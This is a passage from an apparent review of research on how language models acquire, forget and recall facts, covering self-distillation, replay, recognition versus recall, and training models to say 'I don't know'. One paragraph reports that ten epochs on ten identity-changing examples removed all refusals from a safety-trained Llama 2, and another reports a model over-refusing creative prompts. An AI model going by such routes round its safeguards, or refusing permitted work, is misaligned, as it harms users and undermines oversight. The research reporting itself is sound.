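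Attention layers may not be special in this respect. With only the matrix of value vectors in each feed-forward layer trainable, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and its held-out accuracy was 91.8%. With only the other feed-forward matrices trainable, it learned 24.2% and its held-out accuracy was 88.3%. In general, the more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost, whichever weights were trainable. Attention layers can also store facts given enough exposures, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with models that had no feed-forward layers, so training for much longer could weaken the protection.

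The evidence for larger models is unclear. In discussing models with 7 and 8 billion weights, the paper states that updating all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting, and that only one attention matrix should be trainable. But the results it cites are from the 1.5-billion-weight model, where held-out accuracy was 93.1% after updating all the attention weights and between 90.1% and 92.7% after updating single matrices.

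### Rewriting answers to match what the model knows

A long answer can mix claims that the model knows with claims it doesn't, so deleting the whole example wastes useful training data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of removing only the unknown claims. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a crowd-written dataset. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, prepares the data as follows:

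1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each answer into separate claims.
2. For each claim that requires knowledge, it writes five questions.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. A claim counts as known if at least two questions receive an answer that supports it and no more than two receive one that contradicts it.
5. The stronger model rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

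This test classified 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge as known to the base model. After fine-tuning, the models wrote descriptions of 500 varied entities and biographies of 500 people. An automatic checker then compared each claim in these texts with evidence from the web or Wikipedia. The table also includes UNIT, an earlier method that removes claims with a low probability under the base model.

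| Training answers | Entities: supported claims | Entities: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 8,059 (76.6%) | 2 | 5,061 (36.0%) | 4 |
| UNIT | 8,111 (81.2%) | 0 | 5,043 (45.1%) | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 (84.2%) | 55 | 2,561 (56.2%) | 252 |

Recall Rewrite made the models more reliable but less informative. In the biographies, the model made about 7,000 fewer unsupported claims, a figure calculated from the percentages, and 2,500 fewer supported ones. For the varied entities, the same calculation gives 1,300 fewer unsupported claims, but the model also made 1,900 fewer supported ones, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. UNIT removed fewer errors but lost almost no supported claims.

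One of the study's metrics hides this drawback because it counts every refusal as a fully supported answer. The biography score on that metric rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, largely because the model refused half of the requests.

Replacing the human answers with the base model's own did not help. The base model's answers can contain false claims, so training on them still teaches the model to make things up.

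Becker and colleagues also tested whether unknown claims cause the errors. They kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and changed only the share of known claims among the training claims that require knowledge. When all of these training claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. This fell to 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were, so training with half of the claims unknown did nearly as much harm as training with all of them unknown.

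The three training sets each contained 302 refusals, but the model trained on the first set refused 214 biographies, while the other two models refused 13 and 4. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model learns when to say "I don't know" if those answers are paired with unfamiliar questions. In the first set, every example with an unknown claim had its answer replaced with a refusal.

The Recall Rewrite model also refused requests it had no need to refuse. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. In another test, it refused 79.1% of questions about invented things, compared with 50.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, but a smaller share of its refusals was justified. Its average score on four general benchmarks barely changed.

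A second model, OLMo 3 7B, showed a similar trade-off. The current method needs ten answers from the base model for each claim, in addition to the stronger model's work, so the researchers consider it better suited to diagnosis than to preparing large datasets.

### Staged learning of partly known facts

Developers can teach a model new facts by starting with those it already partly knows. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown questions. They then sorted all the questions again and trained on those that were now MaybeKnown, including some that had originally been WeaklyKnown or Unknown. In each epoch of this second stage, they also replayed a sample of HighlyKnown questions at a replay ratio of 0.2.

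After the first stage, 31% of the WeaklyKnown questions had moved into a higher category, although none of them were in the training data. For Unknown questions, the figure was 3.4%. Some changes were due to chance, because the categories depend on sampled answers, but the researchers attribute a significant part of the change to the training.

They suggest that the model infers some facts from related ones. It may also have become better at retrieving facts already in its weights, which would explain why so few Unknown facts improved.

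Even after this cautious training, about 21% of the HighlyKnown questions dropped to a lower category, which is why the second stage included replay. Li and colleagues report that the model acquired 24% more knowledge with their method. But the method requires repeated sorting and helps little with facts that are completely new to the model.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation allows the model to learn new facts but limits how far its predictions can drift from those of an earlier copy. The version in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* works like this:

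1. Train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy, called the teacher.
3. Continue training the model, now called the student, on known and unknown facts together.
4. Run both models on every batch and penalise the student for giving different probabilities from the teacher.

The student's total loss is

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

The task loss is the usual next-token loss. At each token position, the distillation loss is

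τ² × Σ t_y ln(t_y/q_y)

where t_y and q_y are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token y at temperature τ. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree. The method averages this loss over the token positions in the batch. The researchers set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

It may seem odd that the student can learn a new fact while the teacher pulls it towards the old answer. With λ = 1 and, for simplicity, τ = 1, the total loss for a one-token answer is lowest at

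q_y = (target_y + t_y)/2

where the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. Suppose the teacher thinks the invented place Bergadena is in Italy with a probability of 60% and in Greece with a probability of 5%. If the training answer is Greece, the student does best by giving Greece 52.5% and Italy 30%. It now answers correctly, but without much certainty.

Ordinary fine-tuning would keep raising the probability of Greece towards 100% and lowering that of Italy towards zero. According to the interference account, these extra updates also affect the model's predictions about Milan, because Milan's key resembles Bergadena's. The penalty stops the updates once the new answer has a clear lead.

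With self-distillation on the EntityQuestions facts, accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak of 93%, compared with 15 points in ordinary fine-tuning. The student still learned 93.4% of the new facts. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, held-out accuracy ended at about 95%, compared with 85–86% for ordinary fine-tuning. The vectors for real places also moved less under self-distillation, which supports interference as the cause of the damage.

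With a teacher saved before any fine-tuning, the student learned new facts more slowly and had the lowest held-out accuracy, probably because the teacher pulled it back to a model that had not yet learned the format. A larger λ protected old facts better but also slowed the learning of new ones.

The penalty can work when it covers only part of the vocabulary. In an experiment with 10,000 invented places, applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced forgetting from about 10 points to 3, which matched the full penalty. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no benefit. The student seems to need to preserve the teacher's ranking of plausible answers.

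The researchers also tried methods that restrict the weights instead of the predictions. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, while an L2 penalty pulls them towards their values in a saved copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls hardest on the weights that seem most important for known facts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The table shows the best setting for each method.

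| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| L2 penalty | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EWC | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

A much stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Self-distillation avoids most of this trade-off and needs no old training data. It does, however, require memory for a second copy of the model and an extra pass through that copy for every batch.

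### The Alpaca test

The EntityQuestions facts are short and isolated, so the researchers repeated the comparison on Alpaca, where facts appear inside longer responses. They applied the remedies to the raw data, without labels showing what the model knew. After the fourth epoch, a judge model compared responses to 200 instructions with reference responses. The researchers tested the model on known facts after the fifth epoch.

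| Training | Responses preferred to the reference | Known facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation protected the facts with no sign of worse responses. Its 1.8-point lead in preference is within the noise, since the untrained model's score varied by 2 points between evaluations. On facts, the two remedies differed by only two questions out of 229, compared with a gap of about 13 between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning.

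Ordinary fine-tuning scored 86.9% on these facts after its third epoch, higher than either remedy scored at the end of training. Stopping early could therefore have protected the facts just as well in this test, perhaps with slightly worse responses. With either remedy, however, developers do not have to find the right epoch by testing facts they may not have thought to check.

These experiments focus on protecting facts learned in pretraining. Other research, such as *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2025), aims to update the model's factual knowledge. A regularly updated model would have to retain both its original facts and those from earlier updates.

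### A theory of forgetting and replay

Replay mixes old training text with the new. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why this works better than penalising changes to the weights. The paper analyses a single-layer transformer that has no separate feed-forward layers and uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Its attention weights change much more slowly during training than its other weights.

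In this model, every token in the input adds to the score of each possible answer. Training moves these scores towards values that reflect how often each answer appears with each token in the current data. If the new data contain none of the old facts, the final state depends only on the new data, so the old facts disappear.

Replay changes the final state itself. If α is the share of new text in the mixture, the answer frequencies that the model learns for a token are

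p = (1 − α) × p_old + α × p_new

Suppose the name "Anna" appears only with Oslo in the old text and only with Lima in the new. Without replay, the model eventually associates the name only with Lima. With 10% replay, it still gives Oslo a 10% probability, and the rest of the name can help identify which Anna the text is about.

The self-distillation formula has the same form, with α = 1/2. It averages the new answer with the teacher's old prediction, but for questions in the new data rather than the old data. This may be why penalising changes in predictions works so much better than penalising changes in weights.

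Weight penalties such as EWC can change a model's final state as well as how fast it forgets, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that they only slow forgetting is too strong as a general claim. They argue that the change in final state does little for facts, because retaining what a token is linked to would require the penalty to treat every relevant weight as important. In their test on biographies, EWC delayed the loss of old facts but did not change the final state. The strong EWC penalty in the EntityQuestions experiment preserved more old facts, but at the expense of new ones.

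The theory doesn't explain how several tokens combine to represent one person or place, so it can't fully describe interference between similar names in a deep network.

### Replay without the original data

In their biography experiments, Wang and colleagues found that even 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of old knowledge. Replaying one biography for every person worked better than replaying two for half of them, so broad coverage matters more than repetition. But developers who adapt someone else's model rarely have its pretraining data to replay.

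Alternatively, the model can generate text for replay. LAMOL, an earlier method, prompts it with special tokens. The new method, STOC, takes its prompts from the new documents. It runs each document through the model, averages the attention that each token receives, and selects short passages with high scores. The pretrained model continues these passages, and STOC removes duplicates before adding the results to the training data. The theory motivates this choice of prompts by predicting that the model attends most to tokens that narrow down the possible answers.

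The researchers pretrained Pythia-160M on biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it about another 20,000. Before the second stage, it gave the exact answer for 81.3% of the old facts. The table shows its accuracy after continued pretraining on equal amounts of new and generated text.

| Source of prompts | Old facts | New facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random passages | 3.1% | 72.6% |
| LAMOL | 6.0% | 85.3% |
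| STOC | 29.8% | 71.4% |

STOC was clearly the best at preserving old facts, but the model still lost more than half of them, and it learned fewer new ones than with LAMOL. Freezing the first six layers as well raised accuracy on old facts to 33.9%.

The gains with real facts were mostly smaller. On three datasets, the best STOC setting raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on old knowledge by 2 to 3 points over training without replay. In a larger test, the researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on a billion tokens of legal text. Without replay, it scored 23.6% on exam questions about other subjects, which is no better than guessing among four options. It scored 39.3% with LAMOL and 42.5% with STOC, so most of the benefit came from some form of replay.

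Generating replay text takes a lot of compute, since the experiments used roughly as many generated tokens as new ones. The text can also be nonsense, such as a question about "Epabanda sharangas, the mountain goats of the Philippines". Training on such text may preserve the model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

### A late dose of known facts

The timing of old material matters too. In a method they call KnownPatch, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about invented people it had not learned about, then finished with a small set of questions about people it had. To test the effect of timing, they trained another model on the same questions in random order.

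When known facts made up 20% of the data, the late dose brought accuracy on old facts close to that of a model trained only on known facts. On real questions, accuracy was slightly higher. Even a 5% dose was much better than the shuffled data. The benefit also extended to attributes that the late dose did not cover.

The test people did not appear in the late dose, so it can't have retaught the model the facts about them. Those facts must have survived in the weights while the model was failing to recall them. The model's attention to names also recovered, which supports the researchers' view that shifted attention causes some of the damage. Adding the known questions is easy, but developers first have to find out which facts the model knows.

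However, the main comparison measures only old facts. The late dose might weaken the new ones, since the model trains on them first. The researchers also trained for only three epochs by default, while their models needed about 20 to learn most of the unknown facts. The results therefore show that a late dose can restore recall of old facts, but not that a model can keep both old and new ones. Testing that would require applying the dose after the model had learned the new facts, then measuring its accuracy on both.

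## How recall and recognition form

A model that can't recall a fact may still recognise the right answer when someone proposes it. Most of the experiments on forgetting measured only recall, so a lower score could mean the model had lost the fact or just the ability to produce it. Recognition tests help tell the two cases apart.

### Recognition of a fact comes first

*The Future of Facts* tracked recall and recognition as models learned 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six categories such as politics and medicine. One fact is that a remedy named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. The researchers worded each fact in ten different sentences and fine-tuned eight open models on them. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with 3 to 14 billion weights.

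After every epoch, the models answered three kinds of question that never appeared in training. An open question ("What is the cure?") tested recall. Two yes-or-no questions, one with the right cure and one with a wrong cure, tested recognition. The recognition score is the average of the share of right cures accepted and the share of wrong cures rejected, so a model that answers yes to everything scores 50%.

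Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. Recognition could be well above chance while recall was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in the larger models, but Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion weights) still had a gap at the end of training. Training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so developers can't detect the gap from the loss.

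The researchers then continued training on unrelated real facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and levelled off at a higher accuracy. This final accuracy was higher in the larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and trained the models on the edited sentences. The models switched to the new answers and almost stopped giving the old ones. But when asked whether an answer was right, they still said yes to the old one as well as the new one. Both answers can be right for some facts; a disease, for example, can have two cures. The training data also contained no statement that the old answers were wrong.

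The associative memory may explain why the old answer survives. Updates lower a wrong answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so once the new answer leads the old one by 5 nats, the old one has a probability below 1% and updates barely lower its score any further. The old answer may still score far above one that was never true, which could be enough for the model to accept it.

These facts came in short, explicit sentences during fine-tuning, so the timing could differ for facts buried in ordinary pretraining text.

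### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

Researchers can't control the pretraining data of commercial models, so the same study tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 on facts that the web covers to different degrees: S&P 500 closing prices, NBA game scores, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The facts dated from 2002 to 2024, and the web generally covers recent events more fully than older ones.

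The models could neither recognise nor recall the facts with the least coverage. They could recognise facts with more coverage but often not recall them, and they could do both for facts with the most coverage. These three stages follow the same order as in the fine-tuning experiments, although the researchers inferred coverage from the topic and the year instead of counting exposures. Older events tended to be in the earlier stages, and lottery numbers did not fully reach the last stage for any year.

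For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for an average of 84%. Guessing inflates that figure. If the model recognised a share k of the scores and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.84

which gives k = 0.68. Recognition is therefore still ahead of recall after correcting for guesses. Part of the lead could come from rejecting scores that look implausible, which a model can do without knowing anything about the game.

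The paper illustrates the practical difference with two people who disagree about such a score. If each asks the model to check their own version, and the two replies are independent, the model confirms only the correct version 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time, both 10% of the time and neither 18% of the time.

The gap was wider in smaller versions of these models. They kept the ability to accept right answers better than the ability to reject wrong ones, so they were more likely to accept whatever answer was proposed.

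The researchers used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart, to test whether models keep old answers alongside new ones. They asked whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week when it had actually held that rank a few weeks earlier or later. The models rejected these claims less often than claims about another song picked at random from the top ten, especially when the true week was only one away. But Gemini 3 Flash confused earlier and later weeks about equally. A song that reached the rank later isn't an outdated answer, so poor knowledge of dates may explain this result better than a failure to drop old facts. GPT 5.4 made more errors involving earlier weeks, which fits the outdated-answer explanation more closely.

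### Why recognition takes less

A yes-or-no reply is a choice between two tokens. An open answer may need several tokens in a row, each chosen from the whole vocabulary, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong.

As with multiple-choice questions, the number of competing answers matters too. Suppose a few exposures have raised the score of a place's true country 2 nats above each of 199 other countries. When the model has to name the country, the right one gets a probability of

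e² / (e² + 199) = 3.6%

With the same score, the correct country has a probability of e² / (e² + 1) = 88% against a single wrong country. A yes-or-no question is a little harder because it presents one candidate at a time, and the model has to determine whether that candidate's score is high enough.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a general link between producing statements and judging them. They turn a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They test this classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. The share of false statements the model generates is then at least

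2 × (share misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and how often statements are true. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the classifier gets 10% of the statements wrong and δ is negligible, the model must generate false birthdays almost 20% of the time.

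The inequality implies that a model with poor recognition must make errors in generation, but a model with good recognition may still have poor recall. This is consistent with recognition forming before recall, but doesn't prove that it must. The theorem also concerns a classifier built from the model's probabilities, and that classifier may disagree with the model's own answers to yes-or-no questions.

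### Recognising a subject

People can often tell that a name is unfamiliar before they try to remember anything about the person. Some language models have an internal signal with a similar role. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this signal in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2 and reproduced the findings in Llama 3.1 8B.

They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to a property people can name, such as the sentiment of a text.

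The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. For each direction, they then recorded how often it was active at the last token of the name:

separation = share of known names where active − share of unknown names where active

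A direction that is active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find directions that work for every type of subject, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four types.

The best directions were in the middle layers. One, for known subjects, was active on names such as LeBron James. Another, for unknown subjects, was active on altered names such as "Michael Joordan", on the song title "Turquoise Submarine", and on an invented player called Wilson Brown. "Wilson" and "Brown" are both common names, so the signal can't depend only on unusual spelling. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the direction for unknown subjects was active more often and the one for known subjects less often, as expected.

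The sorting is imperfect because a model can guess two attributes correctly or know things about a subject that the researchers didn't ask about. Such mistakes would make the groups look more alike, so they can't easily explain the clear difference between them.

### From the signal to refusals and inventions

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the signal affects behaviour in the chat version of Gemma 2, whose fine-tuning had included examples of declining to answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown subjects and changed its vectors at the last token of each subject's name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction.

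Adding the direction for unknown subjects made the 2-billion-weight model decline nearly every question. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the direction for known subjects reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented details about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

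The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own vectors in those layers, which is far from normal operation. The reverse experiment is more convincing because it added nothing artificial to the vectors. The researchers edited the weights so that no layer could write the unknown-subject direction, and refusals dropped sharply. This suggests that the model normally relies on this direction when it declines to answer.

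The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been fine-tuned to refuse. Pretraining must therefore have produced the signal, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to refusals.

The signal also affects recall directly. The direction for unknown subjects weakens attention to the name in later heads, which carry attributes to the answer position. Dang and colleagues found lower attention to names after fine-tuning on unknown people. A useful experiment would check whether such training also activates the unknown-subject direction on known names. If it does, a model could lose access to a fact because it no longer classifies the subject as known.

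### Confident errors about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their biography model during training on people absent from its training data. The model became confidently wrong about them just as it began to learn facts about the people in the data.

Interference would explain this timing. A new name partly matches the keys stored for many people, so looking it up returns a mixture of their answers, and one city may stand out by chance. During the plateau, there are almost no stored answers to mix.

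On average, the model was less confident about strangers than about people it had trained on, so its predictions carried some information about who was familiar. This doesn't show that confidence can reliably indicate whether any one person was familiar, or that the model had a separate signal like the one in Gemma.

The experiment may also exaggerate the problem. Everyone in the training data appears repeatedly, so being overconfident about a name the model has never seen rarely increases its training loss. Ordinary text keeps introducing new names, and confident guesses about them raise the loss.

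Kalai and colleagues argue that, even without overconfidence, some errors would remain on facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once.

1. By a classic statistical estimate, the share of facts seen only once is also roughly the share of future mentions that will be about facts not seen at all. About 20% of new birthday statements should therefore concern birthdays that never appeared in training.
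2. A calibrated model matches this and gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays it hasn't seen.
3. It can't tell which dates are right, so nearly all of this probability goes to false ones.

The model should therefore be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts. The real figure could be much higher, because models often need far more than one exposure to recall a fact.

The argument explains why models make errors, but not why they state them confidently. A model that gives all 365 dates the same probability of being a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated, yet if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think later training fails to teach models to do this because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess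 with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score.

### Facts that models store but can't recall

A wrong answer about a familiar subject is harder to interpret because the model may have failed to store the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these failures using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

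A fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a setting like the one in which it was learned, which means passing either of two tests. In the first, the model receives the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and has to complete the sentence. In the second, a question replaces the last sentence. The model answers each test eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

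A fact counts as known only if the model also passes four ordinary questions without the article. Two ask for the answer in different words, and two are reverse questions that give the answer and ask for the subject. The model answers these questions both with and without "thinking", which means generating intermediate text before answering.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. With thinking turned off, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and with it turned on they still missed 11% to 12%. Model size mainly affected how many facts were encoded. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion weights) to 23% in the largest (27 billion), and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

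The table below compares Gemini-3-Pro's results on facts from the least and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. We calculated the last row by adding the reported gains from thinking.

| Gemini-3-Pro | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

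So a model of this size stores most rare facts in its weights but has trouble recalling them. Similarly, the models trained on one fixed biography per person stored the facts but tied them to the surrounding text instead of the person's name. An article's opening may likewise provide cues that a short question lacks.

But the definitions make the gap look larger than it is. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all four right just 66% of the time. Real results aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but it still widens the apparent gap. The article's text may also help a model infer some answers, although the researchers tried to choose facts that are hard to guess.

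### Reverse questions and thinking

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But in multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models encode the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

A model that has stored the association in only one direction could produce the same result. In the earlier example of the mayor of Lindvik, an open question about which town Anna Berg governs doesn't name the town, so the model can't look up its mayor. A multiple-choice question lists four towns, so the model can look up the mayor of each and see which one matches. Success on that test shows that the model can use the fact, but not that it has stored the association from mayor to town.

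Thinking may help in the same way, because the model can list several towns and check each. With thinking, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. Reasoning from related facts could explain part of the difference, since a model that lacks one fact about a subject often lacks the related facts it would need to work out the answer. But each question required only one fact, so retrieval is the simpler explanation.

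*The Future of Facts*, by contrast, reports that more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to recall. That study compared levels of effort, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. It also used prices, scores and lottery numbers, which have few associations that could cue recall.

### Hidden knowledge

Calderon and colleagues looked only at what models write. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared that with information in the model's internal vectors. For each question, they formed every pair of a right and a wrong answer and measured

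K = share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score

If there is one right answer and it outranks nine of ten wrong ones, K is 0.9. The ranking can use external scores, such as the probability the model gives the answer or the probability it gives "True" when judging that answer, or internal scores from a simple linear classifier that predicts from the model's vectors whether an answer is correct.

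The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal score was higher than every external score, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Failing to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts therefore does not prove that the model knows nothing about it, and the Unknown label in the PaLM 2-S experiments was based on only 170 attempts.

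The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores involved no such training. That training could have taught the classifier how to read the model's vectors, but not the separate facts in the test. The method also gives the model the right answer to assess, as a yes-or-no question does. The result is evidence of recognition that the model doesn't express, and the information may be too weak to support recall under any prompt.

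### Facts that fine-tuning hides

The same uncertainty applies to facts that a model used to recall. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) opens with a chat version of Llama 2 that refused every harmful request in a safety test, but refused none after ten epochs of training on ten examples that changed its identity. The researchers thought it implausible that so little training could undo what the model had learned from perhaps 100,000 safety examples.

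They call such a loss spurious forgetting, and they also found it in models trained on synthetic biographies. According to the summary in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), brief training on a few old examples can reverse the loss. In such cases, the loss reflects a change in how the model handles the task, and the underlying knowledge survives.

Palit and colleagues found a case in which recall returned without any old examples. They pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. They gave each group half of the possible answers for each attribute, so people in A, for example, came from one set of cities and people in B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people only.

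When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B stayed mostly intact, but recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then declined slowly. The recovered facts must have survived the collapse, because nobody in A appeared in the fine-tuning data.

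### How a shared shift hides old facts

To explain these stages, the researchers built a small associative memory in which the key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

All facts share the vector μ, much as questions about birthplaces share their wording, and each fact also has its own vector eᵢ. In high dimensions these individual vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so any two keys overlap by about α.

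Each update for a new fact therefore also changes the vector of every old fact, in proportion to α. These changes largely cancel if the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, but if the answers all lie in one half of it, the changes add up and move all the old vectors towards that half.

For example, suppose Anna Berg belongs to group A, and the model scores Oslo 5, Lima 2 and Tokyo 1 for her. Only Tokyo is in B's half. If a shift adds 6 points to every city in B's half, Tokyo rises to 7 and the model answers Tokyo. Oslo is still 3 points ahead of Lima, and the model will correctly answer Oslo again if the shift goes away.

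The shift goes away because of normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales each vector to a fixed length. As the shift grows, the part of the vector that identifies the individual fact becomes a smaller share of that length. If that part has length 1 before rescaling and the shift, at right angles to it, has length 3, the part that identifies the fact is 1/√(1 + 3²) = 0.32 of the total length.

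At first the shift helps the model with the new facts, because their individual parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them, and training reduces it. This also makes the old facts accessible again. Without normalisation, the small model never recovered. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the slow erosion of old facts.

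An intervention in the transformer supports this account. For each attribute, the researchers averaged the change in scores across all the old facts in A and subtracted that average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline.

They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on facts it had known before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it in one run on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and in another on the manufacturers of real products. Old facts became harder to recall in both runs but recovered only in the run with invented people. The researchers' explanation is that a product's type is a clue to its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker. The shared shift therefore keeps helping the model with the new facts, and training never removes it.

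For both kinds of new facts, removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version did at the same accuracy on new facts.

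This is good evidence that much of the loss was a loss of access to stored facts, though it comes from only one small pretrained model. It doesn't explain every sudden collapse. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the answers about new people came from the same lists as the answers about old ones, and recall still collapsed within a few hundred steps. A high learning rate may have contributed, since Palit and colleagues found that it deepens the collapse.

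### Training a model to say "I don't know"

In the PaLM 2-S experiments, Gekhman and colleagues found that the model learned Unknown examples more slowly than Known ones. This difference appears only when training compares the model's prediction with the target answer. When someone asks the model a question, there is no target, so slower learning is not evidence of a signal the model could use to decline questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

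A separate experiment in the same study provides better evidence. The researchers took the dataset in which half the examples were Unknown and replaced the answer to each of those examples with "I don't know". The table below shows their results, converted to shares of all test questions.

| Target for Unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real answer | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
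| Real answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At both points, the relabelled model was right on 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer. If it had declined questions at random, this figure would have stayed near 43%. The test subjects were not in the training data, so the model must have picked up something that distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. It can't simply have learned to decline difficult relations such as birthplaces, because each relation had about the same share of Unknown examples. It could still have relied partly on superficial cues, such as what obscure names tend to look like.

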